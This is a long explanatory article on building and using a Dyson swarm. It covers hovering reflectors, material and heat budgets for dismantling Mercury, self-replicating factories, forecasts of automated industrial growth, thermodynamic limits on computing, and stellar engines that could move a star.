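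Putting most of the mass in a heavy ring around the edge of a light mirror reverses this. As the ring sinks, the star pulls it more sideways and less downwards, so light pushes it back up. The ring must hover at a height of at least 0.71 times its radius, or it will slide off to one side. At that height the mirror catches a third of the star's light. In McInnes's example the mirror has only 1.5 percent of the ring's mass.

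A bubble of small reflectors can be made stable by using so many that they shade one another. Light then weakens with distance faster than gravity does, because the reflectors closer to the star block some of it. A reflector that drifts outwards moves into deeper shade and falls back, while one that drifts inwards meets stronger light and is pushed out again. The bubble's own gravity also helps to hold it together.

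The outer reflectors have to be lighter because they receive less light to hover on. Where the cloud has dimmed the star to 37 percent, a mirror can weigh no more than 0.56 grams per square metre. A bare aluminium film at McInnes's minimum thickness could hover until the cloud had blocked about 97 percent of the direct light, but it could not also support a frame there. Light scattered inside the cloud also affects the reflectors, and in McInnes's simple model it can make the outer edge unstable if they have one shiny side and one dark one.

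When the star brightens, a dense cloud of this kind expands a little and settles again instead of blowing away, which answers one of Lacki's objections to statites. Collisions should also be rare and slow, since nothing is orbiting. In *Dust to Dust*, Lacki calls floating elements "an elegant solution" to the problem of tilted orbits, but adds that the balance could fail if the reflectors become less reflective or stop facing the star. Losing direction seems the more serious risk, because McInnes's calculation assumes that each reflector keeps its direction, perhaps by spinning, and many would not after comets had hit the cloud for millions of years.

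McInnes also mentions a compromise between orbiting and hovering. A tilted mirror can use light to lift its whole orbit above the star's equator, so that it circles a point above the star. Such orbits lie in parallel planes and never need to cross, but the mirrors must be very light. By the same balance of forces, a perfect mirror 10 degrees above the equator, as seen from the star, could weigh at most about 4 grams per square metre, and near the poles the limit falls to that of a statite. This might suit a swarm of mirrors, but habitats would be too heavy and would have to stay on ordinary orbits.

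## Where would the material come from, and how fast could a swarm be built?

How much material a swarm needs depends mostly on how heavy its collectors are per square metre. A swarm of statites, at about 1.5 grams per square metre, might take part of one asteroid, while Dyson's habitable layer, at about two tonnes per square metre, might take the whole of Jupiter.

### The mass budget

Suppose the collectors weigh 1 kilogram per square metre, about as much as aluminium sheet 0.4 millimetres thick, and surround the Sun at 0.4 AU, close to Mercury's orbit. A sphere of that radius has an area of

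4π × (6.0 × 10¹⁰ m)² = 4.5 × 10²² square metres

so the collectors have a mass of 4.5 × 10²² kilograms, or 14 percent of Mercury. At 1 AU they would catch no more light but would need six times as much material. Heat is the price of building so close to the Sun. By the same balance that gives 394 K at 1 AU, a closed black sphere at 0.4 AU would settle at 623 K, which is hot enough to melt lead.

The table compares four sources. Its last column shows how heavy the collectors at 0.4 AU could be if the builders used every kilogram.

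| Source | Mass (kg) | Energy to launch 1 kg from the surface | Collector mass per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.13 MJ (Ceres), less elsewhere | 53 g |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9 MJ | 7.3 kg |
| Mars | 6.4 × 10²³ | 13 MJ | 14 kg |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 1,800 MJ | 42 tonnes |

Jupiter has far more mass than anyone would need, but little of it is solid, and each kilogram takes 200 times as much energy to launch as one from Mercury. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) puts the mass of the icy bodies in the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, at about 1.2 × 10²³ kilograms. Most of that is water, ammonia and carbon compounds, which would be better suited to building habitats than mirrors.

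Asteroids are the easiest bodies to lift material from, and some are largely nickel and iron, but they are far from the Sun. Moving a collector from the middle of the belt to 0.4 AU means changing its speed by about 24 kilometres per second, nearly six times Mercury's escape velocity. Thin collectors could do this slowly by using the pressure of sunlight. If they stayed in the belt, they would need 45 times the area to catch the same amount of light.

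Mars is heavier than Mercury, but a swarm at Mars's distance from the Sun would need the whole planet to reach 1 kilogram per square metre. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) compares the crusts of the two planets. Iron makes up 14 percent of Mars's crust but only 1 percent of Mercury's, because most of Mercury's iron sank into its core. Mercury's crust is rich in silicon, magnesium and aluminium. It is about 35 kilometres thick and has a mass of about 7.6 × 10²¹ kilograms, three times that of the asteroid belt. If half of that were usable, it could make a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun with the same mass per square metre as office paper. The builders would need the iron core only for a heavier swarm.

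### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known construction plan comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper mainly about how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The two Oxford University researchers estimated that the launches would take at most six hours of the Sun's output, which they needed a Dyson swarm to collect.

Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power automated mines and mass drivers, which are long magnetic launchers that throw material into space. Factories turn the material into collectors, mostly thin mirrors that focus light onto heat engines. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which pays for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that

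- a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors arrives at Mercury as useful power;
- a tenth of that power lifts material, and the rest goes on processing it or is lost;
- turning material into working collectors takes five years;
- half of the planet is suitable for collectors, which allows 3.92 kilograms per square metre.

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is removed in the last four years. *How to Build a Dyson Swarm* (Pomeroy, 2017) reports that Armstrong had given a figure of roughly fifty years in a 2012 lecture.

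A swarm could be built quickly because each collector soon gathers as much energy as its launch required. Pulling all of Mercury apart takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, its binding energy, or an average of 5.5 megajoules per kilogram. One square metre of collector requires 7.8 kilograms of Mercury's material, half of it unsuitable for building, so launching it takes about 43 megajoules. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers 9,000 watts per square metre. A third of that reaches Mercury, and a tenth of that third is used to lift material, which leaves 300 watts. The collector therefore supplies the energy for its own launch in 1.6 days.

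The five-year wait matters much more. Let N be the area of working collectors, p the 1.6 days and τ the wait. The collectors starting work today were launched with the power available a time τ ago, so N grows at a rate of

dN/dt = N(t − τ) / p

If N grows as e^(st), this becomes

s = e^(−sτ) / p

If material takes five years to go from Mercury to working collectors, the growth rate s is about 1.07 per year, so the swarm doubles every eight months. Growing from one square kilometre to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres takes 55 doublings. Allowing for the slow start and for the last material leaving five years before it starts working, Mercury lasts about 33 years, close to their 31.

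The same formula gives 58 years for a ten-year cycle, 9 years for a one-year cycle and about a year and a half for a one-month cycle. The total time shrinks by a smaller factor than the cycle, because in a short cycle each collector has less time to gather the energy needed to build its successors. Efficiency matters even less: if the collectors delivered a tenth of the power, a five-year cycle would still use up the planet in about 55 years.

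The model's weak point is that it counts the energy for launching collectors but not the mass of the mines, launchers and factories, or the time needed to build them. This equipment must also double every eight months, and near the end it must launch a large part of a planet into space each year. Here Armstrong and Sandberg rely on the general assumptions that people can eventually copy anything nature does and can automate anything they can do. They point out that an acorn is a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. This is a fair proof that self-copying machines can exist, but an acorn grows in a living world that supplies it with air, water and soil.

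### The heat problem

Even a perfect set of machines would have to get rid of its heat. Spreading 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules over 31 years takes an average of 1.8 × 10²¹ watts. If a tenth of that became heat at the surface, each square metre of Mercury would have to radiate 2.5 million watts, and by the Stefan–Boltzmann law

T = (2.5 × 10⁶ / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ ≈ 2,600 K

Rock and iron melt well below that temperature. The average also understates the problem, because the work speeds up sharply. Towards the end, the power beamed to Mercury approaches 10²⁴ watts, and Mercury's surface would have to be more than three times as hot as the Sun's to radiate it all away.

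*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, works through this objection. The most heat-resistant material he found, a carbide of tantalum and hafnium, melts at around 4,000 K. Refrigerators do not help, because their hot side has the same limit. He assumed that each joule of work done lifting material leaves a joule of heat on the planet, and concluded that the job would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years.

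The table extends his calculation to other amounts of heat. It shows how long Mercury would last if the work ran at a steady rate and the surface stayed at the given temperature. The times are somewhat too short because the planet loses surface area as it shrinks.

| Surface temperature | Heat is a tenth of the lifting energy | Heat equals the lifting energy | Heat is nine times the lifting energy |
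|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 1,300 years | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 84 years | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 17 years | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 5 years | 52 years | 470 years |

The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that nine-tenths of the power goes to work other than lifting, and supposes that all of that work takes place on the ground. The nine-tenths share looks realistic, since Shubov estimates that simple aluminium smelting takes 80 megajoules of electricity per kilogram, about nine times the energy needed to launch a kilogram from Mercury. Smelting in orbit would be much better, because the builders could make the radiators as large as they liked.

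Some critics have also argued online that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics, because mirrors cannot heat a target beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface. This limits mirrors to delivering at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts to Mercury, but it does not limit collectors that turn sunlight into electricity, shed their waste heat in space and transmit the power as microwaves. One of the two authors replied that they had meant collectors of this kind, but this does not answer the objection about melting.

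thequantummilkman considered several ways round it, some of them in fun. Pumping the heat into the planet's interior would fail at full power, because the whole of Mercury would warm by more than 1 K a second. Launchers could throw rock a few hundred metres up for a passing satellite to scoop, so that most of the heat ended up in the satellite. Sunlight aimed at one edge of the planet could spin it until it began to fly apart. With the whole output of the Sun, this would take about 11 years, but a civilisation with that much power to spare would already have its swarm.

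His simplest and best suggestion is to make lighter collectors. At 1.5 grams per square metre, a swarm at 0.4 AU needs 7 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, about 7 percent of the mass of Ceres. Even if the builders took it from Mercury, wasted half of what they lifted and left as much heat on the planet as the energy they used for lifting, they could finish in nine years with Mercury's surface at 1,000 K.

The author who answered the critics has since adopted a similar view. He now prefers foil collectors that hover like statites, with heat engines instead of solar cells, and says that Mercury would not need to be mined because the largest asteroids would supply enough material. He expects heat to slow down any mining that is too concentrated, which is another reason to spread the work over many asteroids. He is more concerned about scheduling, or how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment.

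### A small swarm at Mars

A swarm that only partly surrounds the Sun could still be useful. Smith, then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, designed one to supply the 18.5 trillion watts that the world used in 2019. He chose Mars over Mercury mainly because it is easier to reach and its surface is cooler. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese probe, needed more than seven years and nine planetary flybys to reach Mercury, while spacecraft reach Mars in about seven months.

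Smith's swarm consists of 5.5 billion mirrors in orbit around Mars, each 20 metres across with a mass of 290 kilograms. Robots build them from Martian metal, and mass drivers launch them folded up. The mirrors reflect sunlight to stations on the ground, which turn it into electricity and beam it to satellites around the Earth. Smith chose mirrors because solar cells are hard to make on Mars. Silicon cells need boron and phosphorus, which are scarce there, as is carbon outside the atmosphere.

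At most 2.8 percent of the sunlight that strikes the mirrors would reach users on Earth. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as a share of the Sun's whole output, of which the mirrors would catch less than two parts in a trillion. The swarm would weigh 1.6 billion tonnes, slightly less than the steel the world makes in a year.

Smith simulated the swarm's growth, assuming that each mirror takes 10¹² joules to make and launch and that a mass driver fires once every five seconds. With a single driver, the swarm would take about 870 years to build. When he added one driver a year and sent 90 percent of the power back into construction, it took 47. Launching alone accounts for about 41 of those years, so the timetable mostly reflects his choice of one driver a year. He thought that building could start in the late 2030s and that the swarm could supply the Earth with power by 2090, but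 his dates assumed that a large spacecraft would land on Mars in 2024, which did not happen.

The plan has more serious problems than its dates. Smith puts the mirrors 55 kilometres above the surface. Spacecraft arriving at Mars already encounter its atmosphere at about 125 kilometres, and at 55 the drag would bring down a large, light mirror in less than one orbit. At 300 kilometres the orbits would last longer, but the beams would spread over 30 times the area on the ground. Smith also gives Mars's distance from the Sun as 1.88 AU, but 1.88 is the length of its year in Earth years. The distance is 1.52 AU, so sunlight there is about 50% stronger than he assumed and 3.6 billion mirrors would be enough.

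Even those mirrors would cover 1.1 million square kilometres, about three times the area of solar panels needed to supply the same power from a sunny desert on Earth. Smith rejected building the swarm on Earth partly because he thought it would lower all the land by 2.9 metres, but his own figures give about a thousandth of a millimetre. The plan makes little sense as a way of powering the Earth, but it does show that a swarm can be enormous by engineering standards while barely changing the planet it is built from.

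### Factories that build factories

All these plans depend on self-replicating factories, which are automated and build copies of themselves from local material. In 1980, NASA sponsored a design for one on the Moon, and the engineer Robert Freitas designed a self-copying starship whose factory would have weighed about 450 tonnes, but nobody has built either.

Shubov, of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, suspects that a fully independent factory may have to wait until people have settled the Solar System. He proposes an easier "guided" factory, which would make nearly all of its own simple parts and import the complicated ones from Earth. Operators on Earth would run the one on the Moon by remote control, and astronauts would run those farther away. Each factory would have a power station, a plant for producing materials, a plant for shaping and assembling parts, and a transport system.

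Whether this is worth doing depends on the seed mass, which is the mass of the smallest factory that can make all the parts for its own growth, and on how long that factory takes to double its mass and power. Most industrial machines make their own weight in product within a few days, but a machine that makes steel pipe can't copy itself out of steel pipe, so the whole factory takes far longer to double. Shubov expects a large colony within two decades if the doubling time is less than a year.

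Shubov calculates that after about 50 doublings the factory would grow into a Dyson swarm with 10¹⁹ tonnes of structure, housing ten million billion people and generating 3 × 10²⁴ watts of electricity, a little under 1 percent of the Sun's output. That implies a seed of about 9,000 tonnes. A seed a thousand times heavier would save only ten doublings. Shubov estimates that designing the shaping and assembly plant alone could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

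A colony can import complicated parts, but a swarm would need too many. If one billionth of the 4.5 × 10²² kilograms in the mass budget came from Earth, launching it would take 450 million flights by a rocket carrying 100 tonnes. Early in construction, the swarm's factories would have to start making everything themselves, including computer chips.

A self-replicating factory must meet a requirement engineers call closure. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, divides it into three parts. The factory must be able to get every material it contains, generate more energy than its own reproduction uses, and carry the full instructions for making itself. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, tries to satisfy all three by keeping the list of materials short. His list includes iron, aluminium, nickel, cobalt, tungsten, glass, ceramics and silicone plastics. He argues that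 motors and electronics are the critical parts, since a robot is essentially a set of electric motors controlled by a computer.

His group has 3D-printed a working electric motor, although people did some of the assembly by hand. They have poured molten aluminium onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing wires and insulation together, and used a printed motor to unfold and join two panels. A printer that combines melting, extruding, milling and assembly was still under construction when he wrote.

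Electronics are much further from closure. Making chips takes extremely pure materials and some of the most complex machines in existence, so Ellery proposes vacuum tubes, the glass valves that computers used before transistors. They need only a handful of materials, and he would wire them into circuits that imitate networks of nerve cells, which need fewer parts than a digital computer. His group had not yet printed any. Weight is a serious problem, since a modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, and the same number of one-gram tubes would weigh tens of thousands of tonnes. Unless the analogue circuits need vastly fewer tubes than that, a factory built this way could not carry the computing power that robots need to work alone.

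Motors and panels are a small part of a factory, so "imminent" seems much too strong. But Ellery's economic argument is sound if the machine can work. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, he estimates that delivering a one-tonne seed to the Moon would cost 2 billion dollars. If each machine made two others per generation, there would be a thousand after fewer than seven generations, and the delivery cost would be about 2 million dollars per machine.

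### Forecasts of an industrial explosion

Other researchers have instead asked how fast all existing industry could copy itself if it needed no workers. The Earth's economy already has closure, because it makes every chip, furnace and lorry it uses, with people supplying the labour.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. If robots and computers replace the workers, growth is limited only by how fast machines and buildings can produce more machines and buildings.

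Each industry has a payback time, the time its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything that went into it. The economy cannot grow faster than its slowest essential industry allows. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder identifies energy as the slowest with current technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he says he thinks automated firms could raise the growth rate by doing without the buildings and services that exist only for human workers, bringing average factories up to the standard of the best, and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

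If energy use doubled every year, it would rise from today's 2 × 10¹³ watts to the full output of the Sun in 44 years. The Earth could not sustain that growth for long, because waste heat would reach the lower of Balbi and Lingam's two warming thresholds after only nine doublings. Ground solar would delay this a little, but industry would still have to move to space within about a decade of the boom's start. Binder's figure is for industry on the Earth, and no input-output table exists from which to calculate one for a mine on Mercury.

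The plans for space and for Earth need similar numbers of doublings, between about 44 and 60, and differ mainly in how long each doubling takes. A video by the science channel Kurzgesagt suggested that collectors that took a month to build could surround the Sun within a decade. According to Kurzgesagt's *Sources Dyson Sphere*, this estimate assumes 60 doublings of one month each. At one doubling a year, building the swarm would take about half a century.

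Some AI forecasters think that mature technology could finish a swarm in a year or two. Because grass can double its mass in about a month, they expect tiny self-copying robots to do as well in space. Neither the forecasters nor their sceptics had a design for such robots. One sceptic put the chance that known physics rules out robots this fast at 80 percent, though he later admitted that he had underestimated what they could do.

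Even the slower forecast is open to several objections. Binder acknowledges in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Much of the disagreement is over whether machines will replace human labour in almost all jobs or only in many. If people remained essential to even a few steps, those steps would limit how fast production could grow. The American economy also could not change over at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little metal and machinery.

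Scarce elements are another difficulty. A commenter on Part 1 calculated that extracting the world's present output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder says he does not regard raw materials as a hard barrier. Industry would use less of any metal that became expensive, and copper or aluminium can replace silver and gold in many uses. But industry would have to find substitutes for dozens of elements at once while doubling every year.

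Solar panels would repay the energy used to make them much sooner close to the Sun than on the ground. This weakens an objection by a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier essay on the same subject, that solar-powered factories must take longer to double because their panels first have to repay that energy. On the ground, a silicon panel takes roughly a year to do so. At 0.4 AU, sunlight is about 40 times as strong as the day-and-night average on the ground, and a panel that could stand the heat would repay its energy in less than two weeks.

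Forethought reports Binder's view that a fast-growing economy does better with cheap, disposable infrastructure, because equipment built to last ties up resources that could be making more equipment. But disposable collectors would soon fail, and Lacki's collision figures show that a full swarm on crossing orbits can tolerate very few dead collectors. The builders would therefore have to slow down as the swarm filled, or spend a growing share of their industry on collecting wrecks.

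It is therefore physically possible to build a swarm within about half a century of the first factory that can copy itself, if the collectors are light. Any date for that factory is a guess, and even once it exists, doubling every year for 44 years would be unusual. Solar power, the fastest-growing large source of energy today, has doubled its installed capacity every two or three years for decades. At that pace, 44 doublings would take about 90 to 130 years.

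## What could a civilisation do with the whole output of a star?

A finished swarm around the Sun would give its builders 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses now. In most proposals, this power supports people or runs computers. In a few, it moves the star or makes the star last longer.

### People

If each person used 10 kilowatts, as in Marchetti's cities, the Sun could support

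3.8 × 10²⁶ W / 10⁴ W = 3.8 × 10²² people

which is nearly five trillion times the present population.

That figure depends on converting all the sunlight into useful power. Collectors that turn 30 percent of the light into electricity would need 33 kilowatts of sunlight to deliver 10. Unless people live on Marchetti's microbes, they also need sunlight to grow crops. An ordinary crop stores only about 1 percent of the sunlight it receives as food, so a diet of 100 watts takes another 10 kilowatts of light. At 43 kilowatts per person, the Sun could support about 9 × 10²¹ people.

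Building material would run out long before sunlight. The wheel that the NASA and Stanford group designed in 1975 needs about 1,000 tonnes per resident, nearly all of it shielding, and Janhunen's roomier habitats need about 10,000. Mercury, Venus, the Earth and Mars have a combined mass of 1.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms, enough for about 10¹⁹ people in wheels or 10¹⁸ in Janhunen's cylinders. Even the larger population would use only about a thousandth of the Sun's light. If 9 × 10²¹ people shared the same mass, each would have 1.3 tonnes for walls, air, soil and shielding. The giant planets contain perhaps several dozen times as much rock, metal and ice, but most of it lies deep beneath their hydrogen. Some arguments about the long-term future give great moral weight to populations this large, and their size depends far more on mass than on power.

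### Computers

Computers could use much more of the light, because they need no soil or air. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 how little energy they could get by on. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so two possible states become one. Entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, cannot fall overall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, which is k ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Passing that to surroundings at temperature T takes at least

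E = kT ln 2

of energy, which ends up as heat. At 300 K this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's output would pay for

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second

Present chips give off roughly ten thousand times more heat than theory requires, according to *Metastable Dynamical Computing with Energy Landscapes* (2026). At that efficiency, the Sun's whole output could power about 10⁴³ bit erasures per second.

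The limit applies only to erasing bits. A computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything by keeping all its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running backwards to where it started. But it still has to erase bits to clear memory for new data and to correct the errors that heat causes.

### Matrioshka brains

Under Landauer's formula, colder computers need less energy to run, since an erasure at 30 K takes a tenth as much as one at 300 K. Bradbury's matrioshka brain, a set of Dyson spheres one inside another, named after Russian nesting dolls, seems to take full advantage of this. The innermost sphere computes with sunlight and gives off heat at, say, 1,000 K. The next sphere out runs on that heat and gives off its own at a lower temperature, and so on until the last layer is nearly as cold as space. Each layer uses less energy per computation than the one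 inside it, and the layers appear to use the same energy several times.

*From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as finding materials that survive the heat of the inner layers. It also cites forecasts that somebody could build such a machine by about 2250. These forecasts deserve little weight because they extrapolate trends in chip manufacturing for more than two centuries.

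### Why a sphere is not a power station

Wright raised a more basic objection in his 2023 paper on thermodynamics, where he questioned whether the extra layers would do any good. The usual formulas for a power station's efficiency, the share of its heat that it turns into work, assume that this work leaves the station. On a Dyson sphere nearly all of the work stays and ends up as waste heat, so the temperature of a closed sphere depends only on the star's output and the sphere's size, however efficient its machines are.

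Wright instead kept track of entropy. Thermal radiation of power L at temperature T carries entropy away at a rate of (4/3)L/T, so the same energy carries about 19 times as much entropy when it leaves at 300 K as when it left the Sun's surface at 5,772 K. Computing can fill that gap. If Tₛ is the temperature of the star's surface, the greatest possible number of erasures a second is

r = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/Tₛ)

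For a sphere at 300 K around the Sun, this gives 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, slightly more than the simple estimate.

A second sphere inside the first, at temperature T₁, can use the entropy gap 1/T₁ − 1/Tₛ, which leaves 1/T − 1/T₁ for the outer sphere. These add up to 1/T − 1/Tₛ again, so the two spheres together do exactly as much computing as the outer one would alone. The inner sphere only changes where the computing happens, and the civilisation has to build and steer it.

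The answer differs for what Wright calls dissipative activities, such as keeping a biosphere alive or running a factory. These are useful for the work they involve and do not need to produce a particular amount of entropy. A sphere can do work equal to a share 1 − T/Tₛ of the star's output. That work decays into heat, which a larger, cooler sphere can use to do more work. The total work can exceed the star's output without creating energy, just as several water wheels along one stream can together do more work than the first one alone.

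Wright's remaining case is a sphere that sends energy away as work, for example in a radio beam or a cargo of antimatter. It has less heat to radiate, so it runs colder. At 1 AU it would settle at about 160 K instead of 394 K, and could export up to 97 percent of the Sun's output. Nesting spheres gains nothing in this case because an outer sphere cannot use energy that an inner one has sent away.

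The table applies his formulas to a star at 6,000 K, the round figure he uses.

| Use of the light | One sphere at 300 K | Spheres at 1,000 K and 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at Landauer's limit | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second | the same |
| Dissipative activities | 95 percent of the star's output | 153 percent |
| Work sent away | 95 percent | 95 percent |

For dissipative activities, the inner sphere is worth adding because it increases the total area by less than 1 percent. Colder layers farther out would add much less work for their area. Wright calculates that five spheres, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, would do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, and that infinitely many between the same temperatures would reach 5.4 times. But the sphere at 10 K would have a radius of about 1,500 AU and 810,000 times the area of the one at 300 K.

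Real computers might also benefit from nesting. A chip that uses far more energy than Landauer's limit, in an amount that does not depend on its temperature, behaves like any other dissipative machine and can usefully run on another sphere's waste heat. Bradbury's design therefore suits such chips better than ones that operate at the limit.

### Small and hot

Enlarging the sphere adds little computing for the extra material it takes. The computing rate grows roughly as the square root of the sphere's radius, while its area, and so its mass, grows as the square. Doubling the mass therefore adds only about 20 percent to the computing rate, and doubling the computing rate takes 16 times the mass. Dissipative activities gain even less from a larger sphere. An ideal sphere at 1 AU could put 93 percent of the Sun's light to use. One at 0.28 AU could use 87 percent with a thirteenth of the material,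 though it would run at about 740 K.

Wright finds that a civilisation with too little material to surround its star would do best to place its collectors about 1.6 times the star's radius from its centre. The extra light they catch there outweighs their lower efficiency. Around the Sun, though, collectors at that distance would run at about 4,600 K, hotter than any known solid can survive, so in practice they would go as close as their materials allowed. Wright therefore expects the waste heat of alien industry to be warmer than Dyson supposed.

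Wright's limits assume ideal optical devices called circulators, in which light that enters at port A leaves at port B, and light that enters at B leaves at C rather than returning to A. With these, a sphere could take in starlight without radiating any of its own heat back towards the star.

Removing the circulators changes little. Some of the sphere's heat then lands on the star, but a sphere at 1,000 K would warm the Sun's surface by only about 1 K. Swarms do better without circulators, because their collectors can also lose heat inwards through the gaps. Wright estimates that this could raise the computing rate of a dense swarm by more than 10 percent, and that of a few isolated collectors by up to a factor of two.

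The quality of the engines matters more. An engine that first turns light into heat and has to run at a useful speed is less efficient than an ideal one. By the formula Wright uses for such engines, a sphere at 1 AU would put 74 percent of the light to use instead of 93. With these engines, each extra layer reduces the total amount of computing. Adding a sphere at 1,000 K inside one at 300 K would cut it by about 19 percent.

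### The case for cold

Wright's preference for small, hot spheres depends on material being scarce. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, accepts his formulas but argues that energy would be the scarcer resource for an old civilisation, which would therefore compute at low temperatures. He imagines thin panels orbiting roughly 100 to 3,000 AU from a star like the Sun, where the surroundings are at 5 to 28 K. The haloes are named after Vyacheslav Slysh, the Soviet astronomer who argued in 1985 that builders would choose low temperatures for efficiency.

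Each joule could erase 30 times as many bits at 10 K as at 300 K. A computer far enough from the star would stay that cold without refrigeration. Sunlight there is weak, but a panel big enough to shed the computer's heat at that temperature would also be big enough to collect the light it needs. Refrigerating a computer near the star would cancel the gain exactly, because an ideal refrigerator in surroundings at 300 K needs 29 joules of work to remove one joule at 10 K.

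Radiating one watt at 12 K takes 425 square metres of panel. Garrett assumes the panels are a film of 5 grams per square metre, within the range of present solar sails. Moving all of humanity's present power use to 12 K would then take a fifth of the mass of Halley's Comet in film. Using the Sun's whole output at that temperature would take 0.4 times the mass of Jupiter, or about 130 Earths, which is probably more solid material than all the planets contain.

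Suppose instead that the builders turned the whole Kuiper Belt, 6 × 10²² kilograms by Garrett's figure, into this film. At 12 K it could handle 3 × 10²² watts and perform about 2.5 × 10⁴⁴ erasures a second. At 300 K, less than a tenth of the same film could catch all the Sun's light and perform 500 times as many. The cold computer performs more erasures per joule, but it catches far less light, and the rest escapes into space. It performs more erasures in total only when there is enough film to catch nearly all the light. That is plausible around a dim red dwarf, where a complete swarm at 12 K would take a fifth of the Earth's mass by Garrett's figures.

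Garrett also suggests that the move to cold computing may have begun, because companies are developing solar-powered data centres in orbit. This is unconvincing because, although satellites near the Earth have constant sunlight and a cold sky to radiate into, their chips and radiators run at about the same temperatures as those on the ground.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Since erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilisation might do better to store its energy and wait. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) call this strategy aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and propose it as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens. The radiation left over from the Big Bang now has a temperature of 2.7 K. As the universe expands, that temperature falls exponentially, reaching a floor near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K after about 1.4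 trillion years. An erasure would then take 10³⁰ times less energy than it does today, so the mass-energy of the Earth alone could power more computation than the mass-energy of the entire observable universe could now.

They concede that the full gain is out of reach. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, which the universe will reach in some 270 billion years, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, and waiting longer helps less. The gain would still be more than a hundred-million-fold. By this reckoning, letting the stars burn in the meantime wastes little, because a star turns less than a tenth of a percent of its mass into light. But the civilisation would have to be able to convert matter into energy, defend its territory and stop its own members from using the saved resources early.

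Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that there is no reason to wait. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that a computer's entropy must go into the background radiation, but the universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and can take in more. An engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasing of memory and push the unwanted entropy into the colder one, until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits that this can erase depends only on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky, so the erasing can happen at any time.

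Waiting would help only after the civilisation had controlled all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Even then, it could enclose some of the background radiation before that radiation cooled further, and use it as a new reservoir.

The reply seems right about the thermodynamics, and its conclusion applies to any activity that uses up energy, not just computing. That conclusion does not make a Dyson sphere efficient, though. Bennett and colleagues warn that releasing heat into the open sky too early reduces the computation that can be done later, and a sphere has to release its heat because it cannot store a star's output for long. But the star would radiate that energy into the sky anyway, so using the light first loses nothing.

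### Moving a star

A civilisation could also use the light to push the star. Stapledon's *Star Maker* has races that try to send stars from one galaxy to another, and in 1957 the astronomer Fritz Zwicky suggested driving the Sun to Alpha Centauri with jets of fusing matter. The physicist Leonid Shkadov proposed the best-known design in 1987, a mirror that hovers on one side of the star. McInnes showed how to make such a mirror stable. Light escapes on the other side, and the mirror's gravity pulls the star along, so the pair drifts in the mirror's direction.

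The thrust is at most about L/2c, where c is the speed of light, or 6 × 10¹⁷ newtons for the Sun. This would accelerate the Sun at 3 × 10⁻¹³ metres per second squared. The planets would move with it, since the Sun's gravity accelerates even Neptune 20 million times as much. In the first million years the Sun would move about 1,000 AU from its normal path. According to *Constraints on the abundance of 0.01c stellar engines in the Milky Way* (Lingam and Loeb, 2020), it would gain about 10 kilometres per second in a billion years, compared with the 230 or so at which it already circles the Galaxy. That might be enough to avoid a dangerous neighbour, given a long warning.

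Faster engines would use the star's own matter as propellant. Lingam and Loeb describe a "Star Tug", proposed by Alexander Svoronos in 2020, in which an engine hovering near the star lifts gas from its surface and fires it out as a jet. It would accelerate the star to 27 percent of the speed of light in a few billion years with perfect efficiency, or to 10 percent of the speed of light in about 10 billion years at 20 percent efficiency. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) also describes a 2024 design by Clément Vidal that would steer a pair of stars.

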